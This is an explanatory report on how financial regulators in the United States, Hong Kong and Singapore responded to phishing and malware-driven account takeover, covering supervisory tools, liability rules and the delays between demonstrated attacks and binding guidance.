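# How financial regulators have acted on emerging cyber threats before major incidents

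## Bank supervisors, their tools, and how a delay is measured

Bank supervisors are public bodies that examine banks and can order them to change their practices. Much of their work concerns bad loans and too little capital, but since customers began to bank over the internet in the late 1990s, supervisors have also dealt with theft by computer. Thieves have used fake websites that collect passwords, malicious software that takes over customers' accounts, and fraud through mobile phones. The newest concern is artificial intelligence that finds flaws in software or acts inside customers' accounts. Researchers often prove that an attack can work before criminals profit from it, so a supervisor could in principle act on the proof before losses occur. Measuring how often supervisors have done so requires dating each threat and each response, and identifying the kind of response.

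### Who supervises whom

In the United States, which agency supervises a bank depends on the bank's charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the insured state banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces consumer law at the larger banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, usually alongside a federal agency, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

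Congress created the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) in March 1979 to keep all these examiners roughly consistent. Its members are the five federal agencies and the chair of a committee of state regulators. According to the FFIEC's *Mission* page, the council sets common principles, standards and report forms for examinations but does not regulate any bank. Its documents therefore affect banks only because the member agencies send them to their banks and train their examiners on them.

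Other countries concentrate bank supervision in fewer agencies. The Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority each act as both central bank and bank supervisor. In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England supervises banks' soundness through its Prudential Regulation Authority, while the Financial Conduct Authority oversees how firms treat customers. In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks, and the European Banking Authority writes guidelines and draft technical standards for the whole European Union.

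### From alert to binding rule

A US supervisor's mildest response to a new threat is to publish an alert, which describes the threat, may suggest precautions, and leaves any further response to the bank. Supervisory guidance goes further because it describes what examiners will look for. It may appear as an interagency statement, an advisory, a bulletin or a list of frequently asked questions.

Guidance lacks the force of law. A regulation implements an act of Congress and creates obligations that an agency can enforce. Guidance only advises the public how an agency means to use its discretion, and Congress has exempted it from the public comment procedure that regulations normally go through. The five federal agencies said in a joint statement in 2018 that guidance does not have the force of law. Banking groups then petitioned for a version that would bind future officials, and the OCC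 (2021) approved one in January 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) took effect in May of that year. Under both, examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, and the agency may not bring an enforcement action on that ground.

Examiners cannot cite a bank for violating guidance, but they can refer to the guidance in writing as an example of safe and sound conduct. If a bank lets customers send money abroad with only a password, for example, an examiner can write that the practice is imprudent and exposes the bank to losses, then cite the guidance on logins to show what better controls look like. The legal basis for the criticism is the bank's general duty to operate safely, and the guidance gives detail on how to meet it.

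Critics thought this distinction was too fine. One told the Federal Reserve that "human beings" would struggle to tell criticism based on guidance from criticism that refers to it, but the Federal Reserve disagreed. Guidance is not binding, but the Federal Reserve also refused a request that banks be safe from criticism if they follow the examples in it, because examiners must look at each bank's own circumstances.

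In practice, banks do respond to non-binding guidance. The FFIEC issued guidance on internet banking logins in October 2005 and expected banks to comply by the end of 2006. The FDIC (2007) reported that 92% of the more than 500 institutions its examiners had assessed had put stronger checks in place for high-risk transactions. The agency was reporting on its own success, and the figure leaves out banks its examiners had not reached, but it suggests that banks do not treat such guidance as optional.

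The third tool is the examination finding, which US supervisors call a "matter requiring attention". It goes privately to one bank, whose board must see it and which must then fix the problem. The bar for issuing one has just risen. Under a joint rule of the OCC and the FDIC, in force since November 2, 2026 and set out in the Federal Register (2026), an examiner who finds no actual breach of banking law must show two things:

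- The bank's conduct departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation.
- The conduct has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or could reasonably be expected to do so, or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss, "under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions".

Anything less is a "supervisory observation", which a bank may ignore. The examiner may not demand a plan, track what the bank does, or turn the observation into a formal finding merely because the bank did nothing. The underlying facts can still count in the bank's rating.

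In applying this test to cyber weaknesses, the two agencies named unsupported operating systems and poor patch management as problems that other controls may not readily offset. They also wrote that "reasonably foreseeable" can cover outcomes that are not the most likely one. Their example was the 2022 rise in interest rates, which examiners could have counted against an exposed bank before it happened. But "speculative concerns about future harm" should not support a finding. An attack that researchers have demonstrated but criminals have not yet used falls somewhere between foreseeable and speculative, and the agencies declined to set a numerical threshold that would settle such cases.

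The OCC expects to issue fewer findings and to save banks probably more than $100 million a year. It conceded that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks, though it thought this unlikely. Opponents think such delays are quite likely. In February 2026, senators objected that examiners could act only when harm was likely, "not merely possible or plausible" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). That is the standard for an "unsafe or unsound practice", the ground for an enforcement order; the standard for a finding is somewhat lower. In October, the committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap the higher bar because of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*,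 2026).

An enforcement order has legal force. A supervisor can order a bank to cease and desist from an unsafe practice, including one it has reasonable cause to believe the bank is about to begin. It can also seek fines, and the FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance. Under the new rule, failure to fix a finding does not by itself justify an order. The OCC or FDIC must show a separate ground, such as a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Under the rule, an unsafe practice is conduct that has caused material harm or is likely to.

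An order binds one bank, while a regulation binds every bank it covers, and breaking a regulation is itself a ground for a finding or an order. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, contrasts a codified rule with an unenforceable memo. The rule requires banks to report a serious breach to their regulators within 36 hours. In the memo, the regulators promise to tell banks about the regulators' own data breaches within 72 hours.

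Regulations take a long time to put in place. The OCC and FDIC proposed their rule on findings in October 2025, and it took effect about a year later. The rule on the status of guidance took two and a half years from petition to effect. Agencies can publish guidance without going through the rulemaking process, which is a good part of why most of the US record on new cyber threats consists of guidance.

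### Who bears the loss

The pressure on a bank also depends on whose money the thief ends up with, and US law treats consumers and businesses very differently.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits what a bank can charge a consumer for an unauthorised transfer. The eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, part of a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of federal regulations, sets the limits by how fast the customer reports the problem. If a thief has taken a card, code or other means of access, a customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. A slower customer loses at most $500, but one who lets 60 days pass after the bank sends a statement showing the unauthorised transfer can lose everything taken from the end of those 60 days until the report, if the bank shows that a timely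 report would have prevented the loss.

*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transfers Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives an example in which a thief takes a debit card on Monday and the customer knows at once. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the customer calls the bank on Friday. The customer bears $50 of the first transfer and $450 of the second, which together reach the $500 maximum, and the bank bears the other $200. The bank cannot charge more because the customer was careless, for example by writing the PIN on the card. If the theft involved no card or code, the customer owes nothing for transfers up to the end of the 60 days. These rules cover only unauthorised transfers, which generally exclude payments the customer makes personally, even at a swindler's prompting.

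Business accounts come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted. The version in Minnesota Statutes' *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* is typical. When a thief gets through the security procedure that a bank and a business have agreed on for checking payment orders, the business bears the loss if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith. The payment then counts as the customer's own, "whether or not authorized". Otherwise, the bank generally bears the loss.

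A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable. The judge considers the customer's wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. A business that turned down a reasonable procedure and agreed in writing to rely on a weaker one is bound by that choice.

Guidance can also affect banks through lawsuits, independently of examiners. The law firm Day Pitney's memo *Updated Regulatory Guidance for Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment* (2011) observed that when businesses sued their banks over stolen money, lawyers and courts looked to the FFIEC's 2005 guidance as the minimum standard of care. A bank could lose such a case partly because it had not met the guidance, even though the guidance had no legal force.

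### Six dates and two delays

Six dates describe how a threat and the response to it unfolded. The last column of the table gives an invented case.

| Date | What counts | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Researchers, testers or a developer show publicly, under controlled conditions, that the attack works | March 2030 |
| First criminal use | Criminals use the attack on real targets | January 2031 |
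| First large losses | A credible source documents substantial thefts | September 2031 |
| First alert | A supervisor publicly warns banks of the threat | November 2031 |
| First specific expectation | A supervisor publishes something that banks should do about it and that an examiner could check | June 2033 |
| Compliance date | Examiners start to assess banks against the expectation | January 2034 |

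The demonstration-to-guidance delay runs from the first demonstration of an attack to the supervisor's first specific expectation, here 39 months. The loss-to-guidance delay runs from the first large losses to that same expectation, here 21 months. If the supervisor had published its expectation in May 2031, the first delay would have been 14 months and the second minus 4, because the guidance would have come before the losses. A long demonstration-to-guidance delay is not always a failure, since many demonstrated attacks never lead to crimes worth a supervisor's time, but a long loss-to-guidance delay is harder to excuse.

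The alert needs its own row because it warns banks of a threat without setting a standard for them to meet. In the invented case, the supervisor issued the alert 2 months after the losses appeared. Counting it as guidance would give a delay of 2 months, although banks waited 21 months for a standard. Leaving it out would hide the fact that the supervisor knew of the threat for 19 months before asking banks for anything in particular.

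A document's title does not establish whether it requires banks to act. The FFIEC issued its 2001 paper on electronic banking logins as guidance, but the FDIC later wrote that it "did not require action" and that most institutions did not act on it.

Some of these dates are less certain than others, especially those of the first losses. According to the same FDIC article, banks were reluctant to discuss internet fraud and often absorbed the cost themselves to avoid bad publicity. The first documented losses may therefore come well after the first real ones, which would make the measured delay between loss and guidance too short. The dates of published expectations can make the delay look too long. The Federal Reserve says it can use its powers without guidance in place, and examination findings are confidential, so examiners may have pressed individual banks about a weakness before any supervisor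 published anything on it.

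## 1997–2006: Phishing and the end of password-only banking

US supervisors began writing to banks about online security in the late 1990s. The FDIC sent out a paper on internet security risks in December 1997, and in August 1998 the OCC issued a bulletin on "PC banking", in which customers connected to the bank from a home computer. A password was a reasonable check on identity at the time. Customers dialled directly into the bank with software it had given them, so thieves had few chances to steal login details in transit, as the FDIC recalled in 2007.

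Dial-up connections were slow, however, and banks found it expensive to distribute software and keep it up to date. With the web, they no longer had to do either, because customers could use the browser they already had. But banks also lost control over how customers reached them. Customers had to find their bank's login page among millions of others, any of which could look like it, and the bank received only a username and password, which anyone in the world could type.

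On August 8, 2001, the federal agencies first set out a common view of logins in FFIEC guidance that the FDIC passed to its banks as *Authentication in an Electronic Banking Environment* (2001). It describes three kinds of evidence, or "factors", that customers can offer: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a card; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Multifactor authentication means checking at least two of them, as a cash machine does with a card and a PIN.

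The agencies wrote that passwords and PINs were "widely accepted as commercially reasonable" for checking an account or paying bills online. For high-risk transactions, they cautioned that one factor might not be enough and that multifactor techniques "may be necessary". But they suggested a bank could strengthen a one-factor system by asking for a second password at a later point.

The agencies had in mind attackers who guess passwords with a program, capture them as they cross the internet, or break into the bank and copy the password file. They advised banks to encrypt passwords, lock an account after about five failed attempts and think about password length, since many retail systems still accepted four characters. These measures help against a thief who does not yet have the password but not when the customer hands it over, and the agencies did not discuss fake websites.

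Most banks did not act on this guidance, which formally required nothing. Acting on it probably would not have protected many customers from what came next, since a bank could read it as approving bill payment with a password alone.

### How phishing works

Phishing means tricking people into giving their login details to an impostor. The FDIC's *Putting an End to Account-Hijacking Identity Theft* (2004) describes the usual attack on a bank's customers, which runs as follows:

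1. The thief copies a bank's login page and puts the copy on another website.
2. The thief sends out e-mails in the bank's name, warning of a problem with the recipient's account and giving a link to "fix" it.
3. Some of the recipients do bank there. A few of them follow the link and type their username and password into the copy.
4. The thief collects these details and either uses them or, more commonly, sells them.
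5. Whoever ends up with them logs in to the real bank as the customer, adds a payee that the thieves control, and sends it money.

Phishing is cheap enough to work at low response rates. Industry estimates collected by the FDIC suggested that up to 5% of recipients responded. The fake sites stayed up for an average of 2.25 days, and many of the attacks came from abroad, so the sites were hard to shut down in time. Closing a site also did not protect customers who had already typed in their passwords. Thieves impersonated the FDIC six times in a year, presumably because most Americans who received the e-mail would have an insured account somewhere.

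A stronger password does not protect against phishing, because the fake page receives whatever the customer types. The bank checks identity by comparing what someone types with what it has on file, so a thief can use the stolen characters to pass the check. A twenty-character password is as easy to steal this way as a four-character one, and so is the answer to a security question about the customer's mother. The customer still has the password afterwards and may not notice that anyone else has it.

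Customers type in a one-time code, a short-lived number from a device or text message, just as they type in a password, so a fake page can collect it too. But the code from a typical device in 2004 expired within a minute, usually before thieves tried to use what they had collected.

Researchers demonstrated the basic technique well before criminals used it against banks. By early 1997, Edward Felten and colleagues at Princeton University had described "web spoofing" and built a working version, in which an attacker puts a false copy of the web between a victim and the real sites and reads whatever the victim types.

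The first phishing attack on a bank is hard to date because banks kept quiet about fraud. In November 2003 the American Bankers Association's journal ran an article called "Gone 'Phishing'", which FDIC staff later cited as their source for saying that phishing had become the most common way to steal account details. The OCC warned banks about e-mail fraud against their customers in September 2003, and the FDIC followed in March 2004.

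The evidence of losses dates from about the same time. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, received 1,638 complaints in 2001 from identity theft victims about unauthorised electronic transfers, and 10,315 in 2003. Some of that rise may be because more people had heard of the complaint service.

### The FDIC's study and the industry's objections

In December 2004 the FDIC published its study of "account hijacking", also called account takeover, in which a criminal gains control of a customer's account and can move money out of it. Staff gathered published surveys and trade reports, looked at the websites of several of the largest banks, and rated the available technologies by how effective they were and how easy they were to install and use. They did not compare costs, saying that prices varied too much.

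The study's best-known number is that almost 2 million US adult internet users suffered this kind of theft in the year to April 2004. In the summary, staff credited the estimate to the Federal Trade Commission, but the source in the references is a June 2004 note by Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner. Litan estimated that 1.98 million people were affected in that year and another 2.48 million before it.

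Over half of the victims believed they had received a phishing e-mail, but only 5% remembered giving away information in reply to one. Litan concluded that thieves had used stolen account numbers or passwords in most cases not committed by insiders. Insiders could have committed many of the thefts, since some analysts blamed them for 65% to 70% of identity theft. The FDIC called the estimate "of limited value" because Gartner had not explained its method. It knew of no estimate of the money lost to account takeover alone, and it called the problem "as yet relatively small".

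The case for action therefore rested less on losses than on the weakness of single-factor logins. The vast majority of banks let customers in with a single factor, and anyone who stole it had the same access as the customer. The staff judged that a second factor would have stopped "almost all the phishing scams in use today". They recommended that banks and government consider four steps: upgrading passwords to two-factor authentication, using software to scan the web for fake bank sites, educating customers, and sharing information about attacks. The recommendations were not binding on banks and did not include instructions for examiners on what to check, but the FDIC announced with the study that it was considering guidance for 2005.

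The FDIC received 70 comments, 32 of them from companies that developed and sold security products and so stood to gain from a mandate. Eight trade associations for financial institutions replied, and most opposed any regulation or guidance as premature. Seven warned that customers would resist installing hardware or software on their computers, and four doubted that the benefits would cover the cost. Two complained that the FDIC had not discussed costs at all. Six said that two-factor authentication was no "panacea" and that many of the technologies were not ready for wide use.

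The FDIC replied in June 2005 in *Putting an End to Account-Hijacking Identity Theft Study Supplement* (2005). It pointed out that none of the commenters who predicted customer resistance had cited a survey. It also cited outside firms' surveys suggesting that poor security could drive customers away too. In one, 14% of online consumers said worries about phishing would make them stop banking or paying bills online, and 20% said they would not sign up. In another, almost three-quarters of internet users who did not bank online said they probably would if security improved. The second survey came from Entrust, a company that sells security products, so it was not strong evidence either.

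Consumers' survey answers also differed from what they would accept in practice. Participants in the FDIC's 2005 meetings on identity theft reported that consumers wanted tighter security but often would not accept fees or inconvenience to get it, according to the FDIC's *Online Delivery of Banking Services*.

The FDIC conceded more on cost. It still gave no general figure, but it explained that a large bank spreads the start-up cost over more customers and may buy devices at a discount, so a scheme that is reasonable for a large bank may be too expensive for a small one. It then described seven further technologies, most of them cheaper than those in the study and less visible to the customer. Several work entirely on the bank's side. For example, a bank can estimate where a login comes from, or check whether it comes from the customer's usual computer.

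It also listed banks that were already using stronger logins. In Europe, Rabobank, SEB and Swedbank had fully deployed devices that generate one-time codes for internet banking. Most of the listed US banks that had adopted such devices gave them only to business customers, while E-Trade Bank was piloting them and Wachovia was considering them. The list was not exhaustive, but the claim that the technology was immature is hard to accept when US banks were already using it to protect their largest accounts.

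Some commenters objected that a thief could intercept a customer's one-time code and relay it to the bank before it expired, known as a man-in-the-middle attack. The FDIC answered that such attacks were difficult and accounted for only a small share of fraud, so it made little sense to reject a technology because of them. That was fair in 2005, but criminals automated the relay within a few years.

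The objections led the FDIC to change its first recommendation. In December 2004 it had favoured upgrading passwords to two-factor authentication, but in June 2005 it wanted banks to supplement passwords with multifactor authentication "or other layered security". Layered security means placing different controls at different points of a transaction, so that one can make up for the failure of another. The new wording allowed banks to keep passwords and add checks that customers would barely notice.

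### The guidance of October 2005

On October 12, 2005, the FFIEC agencies replaced their 2001 guidance. The Federal Reserve sent the new text to its banks and examiners the next day in *Interagency Guidance on Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment* (2005). The agencies no longer accepted a password, or any other single factor, as a bank's sole safeguard for high-risk transactions, meaning any that let someone see a customer's information or send money to another party.

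This definition covers most online banking, since paying a bill sends money to someone else and opening an account page usually reveals personal information. In 2001 the agencies had written that passwords were widely accepted as commercially reasonable for looking at accounts and paying bills. In 2005 they revised the sentence to say only that passwords "have been widely used" for these purposes. The change also mattered outside examinations, because who bears the loss when a thief empties a business account depends on whether the security procedure was commercially reasonable.

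The agencies left it to each bank to work out what it needed, by way of a risk assessment. The bank had to:

- identify every type of transaction and level of access in its internet services;
- identify the controls on each, including the method of login;
- be able to judge how well those controls worked against current and changing risks.

If a bank found single-factor authentication inadequate, it had to add multifactor authentication, layered security, or "other controls reasonably calculated to mitigate those risks". The guidance applied to both consumer and business accounts, and the agencies did not endorse any particular technology.

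In *Online Delivery of Banking Services*, the FDIC showed how a bank might rank online activities by risk. Reading about new products carries little risk and needs no strong control. Next come viewing a deposit account, viewing an account that also has automatic bill payment, and moving money between a customer's own accounts. For these, the bank should choose controls according to the harm a thief could do. Sending money to a third party carries the most risk and should require more than a password, such as a code from a device.

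Beyond logins, the agencies suggested that banks look for unusual patterns in customers' activity and require an employee to intervene before any transfer above a set limit goes through. They also wanted banks to measure whether customer education worked, for example by counting how many customers reported attempts to steal their passwords. The 2001 guidance had already mentioned monitoring and transaction limits.

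The main change was that the agencies set a deadline, giving banks a little over 14 months, until the end of 2006, to conform. The Federal Reserve told its examiners to start assessing progress and to document any bank that had not conformed by the deadline. The FDIC warned that examiners might criticise banks that had not dealt with the risks they found.

This was the first specific US expectation aimed at phishing. The delay between losses and guidance was 16 months counted from the Gartner estimate of June 2004, or about two years counted from the complaints of 2003. The guidance came more than eight years after the Princeton demonstration.

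Many bankers took the guidance to mean that they had to introduce multifactor authentication. So did the companies that sold it, and Digital Transactions, a trade publication, described a "land rush" of vendors hoping to profit from the deadline. The mistake is understandable, because the agencies had called multifactor methods more reliable and passwords alone inadequate, and a reader had to notice the words "or other controls" to see that banks could comply without multifactor authentication.

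On August 15, 2006, the FFIEC (2006) released 35 questions and answers to clear this up. SecureIDNews' *FFIEC FAQs create more questions for banks considering multifactor authentication* quotes one answer as "No, the guidance does not call for the use of multifactor authentication." Banks that had waited for an explanation now had four and a half months to comply. The FDIC was still correcting the misreading in 2007.

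### What banks installed

The FDIC found that 92% of more than 500 institutions had complied, but not all of them had necessarily introduced a second factor. Most banks under the FDIC's supervision buy their technology from outside companies, and regulators had examined these companies' login products. The FDIC wrote that many of the products were not "true multifactor authentication" but could still meet the guidance, especially in combination.

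For consumer accounts, most banks combined estimates of the customer's location with checks on the customer's computer and the internet address of the connection. Some also displayed a picture that the customer had chosen at enrolment, so that its absence would reveal a fake site. If something looked wrong, the bank asked a challenge question that the customer had answered in advance.

If a thief in another country phished a customer's password, the bank would not recognize the thief's computer or location, so the password alone would no longer open the account. But the fallback was to ask the customer questions, and a fake page could ask for the answers as easily as for the password. The FDIC saw part of this problem, warning that unless the questions changed from session to session, they were "little more than another password".

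It is less clear whether fraud fell as a result. Bankers told the FDIC that online fraud was down, but the agency concluded only that the guidance "may have had a positive effect". Most of the banks that had not yet complied planned to. Many of these were waiting for a product from the small regional technology companies they depended on. A few may have delayed in the hope that the agencies would extend the deadline, but the agencies did not extend it.

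### Hong Kong and Singapore

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) moved first. On June 23, 2004, nine days after the Gartner note, it sent its banks a circular, *Strengthening Security Controls for Internet Banking Services* (2004). The HKMA told them that nobody had yet reported a financial loss from a fake bank website in Hong Kong. Customers overseas had lost money, however, and it wanted banks to prepare for more sophisticated fraud at home. The loss-to-guidance delay is negative when measured by local losses, but the HKMA was responding to real thefts in other countries rather than to a laboratory demonstration.

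A working group of the Hong Kong Association of Banks agreed that banks should, at a minimum, offer retail customers two-factor authentication for high-risk transactions. The HKMA endorsed this standard and gave banks one year to meet it. High-risk transactions included at least transfers to third parties the customer had not registered beforehand and changes to sensitive details such as an address. Banks could choose between digital certificates, devices that generate one-time codes, and codes sent by text message. A bank that thought it did not need a second factor had to document why, and the HKMA would review its reasoning.

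In September 2004 the HKMA added precautions against fake e-mails in its *Circular on precautionary measures against fake e-mails or websites* (2004). Banks should no longer e-mail customers links to their transaction sites, and they should tell customers that they would never do so. Customers who knew this rule could dismiss any e-mail with such a link as false, without judging how convincing it looked.

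The June 2004 circular let customers decline the second factor once the bank had explained the risk. By the launch on May 30, 2005, customers had to use it for high-risk transactions (HKMA (2005), *Launch of Two-factor Authentication for Internet Banking*). In a speech that day, the HKMA's deputy chief executive, William Ryback, said that several supervisors elsewhere were still consulting their banks (Ryback (2005), in *Launch of Two-factor Authentication for Internet Banking*).

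By the end of 2005, 21 institutions had introduced two-factor authentication and about 940,000 customers had registered for it, according to *Financial and Monetary Affairs*, a chapter in the Hong Kong government's yearbook. A year later there were 30 institutions and about 1.4 million registered customers. Hong Kong then had around 3.8 million personal internet banking accounts, up 15% in 2006. One customer can hold several accounts, so these figures do not give the share of online banking customers who had registered. But they do not suggest that customers abandoned online banking, as US commenters had feared.

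Singapore went further than the United States. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) had published guidelines on internet banking in March 2001, according to *Banks should enhance username security says MAS*. In November 2005, a month after the FFIEC guidance, it wrote to bank chief executives expressing "serious doubts" about the security of existing systems. It expected every internet banking system to offer two-factor authentication by December 2006, as Singapore Press Holdings' *MAS Tells Banks To Make Online Services Safer* (2005) reported.

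Standard Chartered met the deadline by texting its consumer customers in Singapore a code to enter in addition to their password. It began doing so in November 2006 and planned to offer a code-generating device as an alternative from October 2007, according to its *Online Banking Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

| | United States | Hong Kong | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specific expectation | October 12, 2005 | June 23, 2004 | November 2005 |
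| Scope | High-risk transactions, including access to customer information | High-risk retail transactions, such as transfers to unregistered third parties | All internet banking systems |
| Control | Multifactor authentication, layered security or other suitable controls | Two-factor authentication | Two-factor authentication |
| Deadline | End of 2006 | June 2005 | December 2006 |

MAS also took a harder line than the US agencies on unsafe systems. Its *Internet Banking and Technology Risk Management Guidelines* (2008) told banks not to run a system if they could not adequately control the threats to it. The US agencies had accepted several kinds of control and judged them against each bank's own assessment of its risks.

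Hong Kong was 16 months ahead of the United States, even though the HKMA and the FDIC were looking at the same kind of fraud in mid-2004 and Hong Kong had fewer losses. Hong Kong's banks were more receptive and had agreed on a minimum standard before the HKMA asked for one, while most of the US trade associations that wrote to the FDIC were still calling any guidance premature in February 2005. The HKMA also had only one set of banks to persuade, whereas the FDIC needed the agreement of four other federal agencies.

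## 2006–2012: Account takeover by malware

Most of the security checks that US banks installed by the end of 2006 detected unfamiliar computers, so they did little to stop a thief who had taken over the customer's own computer. Within a few years criminals were using malware to do this on a large scale, stealing mainly from small businesses, whose accounts US law protects much less than consumers'.

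### How malware got past the login

The simplest tool was the keylogger, a program that records every key a victim presses and sends the record to the thief. The US agencies described it in the FFIEC's *Supplement to Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment*, published on June 28, 2011. A victim could pick up a keylogger by opening an e-mail attachment, clicking on an infected advertisement or just visiting an infected website. Antivirus programs often missed keyloggers.

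In 2009 criminals sent millions of e-mails in the name of NACHA, the association that sets the rules for the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network, which carries US payroll and other batch payments. The e-mails reported a rejected payment and linked to a false report about it. According to NACHA's *Corporate Account Takeovers Can Lead to Fraudulent Transactions* (2009), anyone who clicked on the report installed the malware.

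A keylogger records both the password and the answers to the bank's challenge questions. Many banks also recognised a customer's computer by a cookie, a small file the bank had stored on it. Thieves could copy the cookie to their own computer and connect through a proxy, an intermediary machine that hid their location. Their login then had the correct password and answers and appeared to come from the customer's computer.

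One-time codes held up better because they expire after 30 to 60 seconds. A thief who reads the keylogger's record the next morning finds a useless code, so the thief has to use it immediately. An attack of this kind could run as follows:

1. The customer opens the bank's website and types in a username, a password and the current code.
2. The malware sends all three to the thief and shows the customer a page claiming that the bank's site is down.
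3. The thief logs in to the real bank before the code expires.
4. The thief sends money out while the customer waits for the site to come back.

In the most advanced version, called a "man-in-the-browser" attack, malware in the customer's browser alters payments after the customer logs in with a valid code from the usual computer, so the thief does not need to log in. If the customer pays a supplier $5,000, the malware changes the payee and the amount before the order leaves the computer, while the screen still shows $5,000 going to the supplier. Gartner reported that by December 2009 such attacks had already beaten one-time codes and could also defeat chip cards and fingerprint checks that relied on the browser (SecureIDNews, *Two-factor authentication is vulnerable* (2009)).

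The table shows how each control fares against the three attacks.

| Control | Keylogger | Relayed one-time code | Payment altered in the browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Recognised computer | Fails if the thief copies the cookie | Fails if the thief copies the cookie | Fails, because the customer's own computer sends the payment |
| Challenge questions | Fails once the customer has typed the answers | Fails once the customer has typed the answers | Fails, because the customer answers them |
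| One-time code at login | Works, because the code has expired | Fails | Fails |
| Phone call to confirm payee and amount | Works | Works | Works if the customer checks the details |

To get the money out of the country, the thieves first sent it to "money mules", people in the United States they had recruited through work-at-home advertisements. A mule withdrew the money, kept perhaps 5% to 10%, and wired the rest abroad. Many transfers were for around $9,000, apparently because the thieves thought banks looked harder at transfers of $10,000 or more.

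### What was foreseen in 2005

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier described both the relay and the hijacked session on March 15, 2005, seven months before the FFIEC guidance on internet banking logins. In *The Failure of Two-Factor Authentication*, he argued that two-factor authentication "solves the security problems we had ten years ago", when attackers eavesdropped and guessed passwords. Attackers had since turned to fake websites and malware. A fake website could relay a one-time code to the bank as easily as a password, and malware could wait for the customer to log in. Schneier predicted that banks would spend millions on code-generating tokens and that early adopters might see fraud fall for a while as thieves moved to easier targets, but he thought total fraud would barely drop in the end.

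Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that if a code expires within a minute, the thief has to build a complex automated system or wait for the victim to log in, whereas a stolen password still works a week later. Schneier conceded that two-factor login was "not useless". However, the short expiry helps only while the automated system is too much trouble to build.

In June 2005 the FDIC set aside warnings about relay attacks because thieves typically collected login details automatically and used them later, usually by hand. A code that expired in between was useless to them, so the FDIC called tokens an effective defence.

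The guidance of October 2005 followed this reasoning. The agencies listed malware among the risks banks should consider and defined it as software that captures passwords and account numbers. In an appendix, they called tokens "secure" because the codes are random and expire quickly, which makes a code captured by a keylogger much harder to use. This was correct for keyloggers, but the agencies did not mention attackers who relay the code immediately. The Idaho Department of Finance's *Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment* (2020) reproduces the passage unchanged as guidance for credit unions without federal insurance.

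The same appendix described out-of-band authentication, which would have worked against all three attacks. With this method, the bank checks a payment through a different channel from the one the customer used to order it. For example, when a company requested a transfer, the bank would phone someone there to confirm the amount. Commercial banks had done this for years. But the agencies listed it for information only, as one of about a dozen techniques, and a bank could comply without it.

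In July 2006, criminals targeted Citibank's business customers with a false security warning that linked to a website asking for their password and token code. The site, based in Russia, automatically used these details to log in to the real bank, according to Pinsent Masons' *Phishers rip into two factor authentication*. Schneier (2006) pointed out in *Failure of Two-Factor Authentication* that the site also passed made-up details to Citibank and showed an error if the bank rejected them, so a customer who tested it that way would think it was real. He wrote that he had predicted this the year before.

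The internet security firm Netcraft counted nearly three dozen such phishing sites aimed at Citibank's business customers (BankTech, *Phishers Beat Citi's Two-Factor Authentication*). iTnews' *Man-in-the-middle attack on Citibank users concerns experts* reported that the attack was among the first of its kind and that Gartner's Avivah Litan expected more.

Banks then still had more than five months to comply with the 2005 guidance. The agencies could have warned them that tokens alone would not be enough, but did not revise the guidance for almost five years. That is probably a fairer measure of the delay than the six years and three months since Schneier's essay, which predicted the problem but did not demonstrate it.

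In the agencies' defence, few US consumers had tokens, and the Citibank attack did not require malware. Thieves also had little reason to build sophisticated tools while most US banks relied on cookies and challenge questions, which a keylogger could defeat.

### Small businesses and the alerts of 2009

Small businesses made better targets than consumers. Many could send ACH and wire transfers online, which most consumers could not. A thief could add false names to a payroll file and hide the theft among real wages. Small firms also had fewer people than large ones to look after their computers, and many did not check their accounts every day.

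The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), an industry body, sent a confidential alert about the thefts to a few hundred bankers and police officials on August 21, 2009. Brian Krebs, who was covering the story for *The Washington Post*, had obtained a draft. According to the draft, the FBI believed the thieves were stealing at least $1 million a week. The draft also warned that the total cost was likely to reach "hundreds of millions of dollars" if nothing changed. Both figures were missing from the final version, according to Krebs (2010). Litan told him that banks feared anything that would make customers lose confidence in online banking, because online banking saved the banks so much money.

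The FDIC published its own alert on August 26, 2009, which the blog ePayment News (2009) reposted. The FDIC said that over the past year it had seen more reports of unauthorised transfers and larger losses, mostly from business customers. It explained that criminals had designed the malware to get around online authentication, and it referred banks to its existing publications, including the 2005 guidance and the August 2006 questions and answers. A bank that followed this advice might therefore have adopted the same controls that the malware was already getting past.

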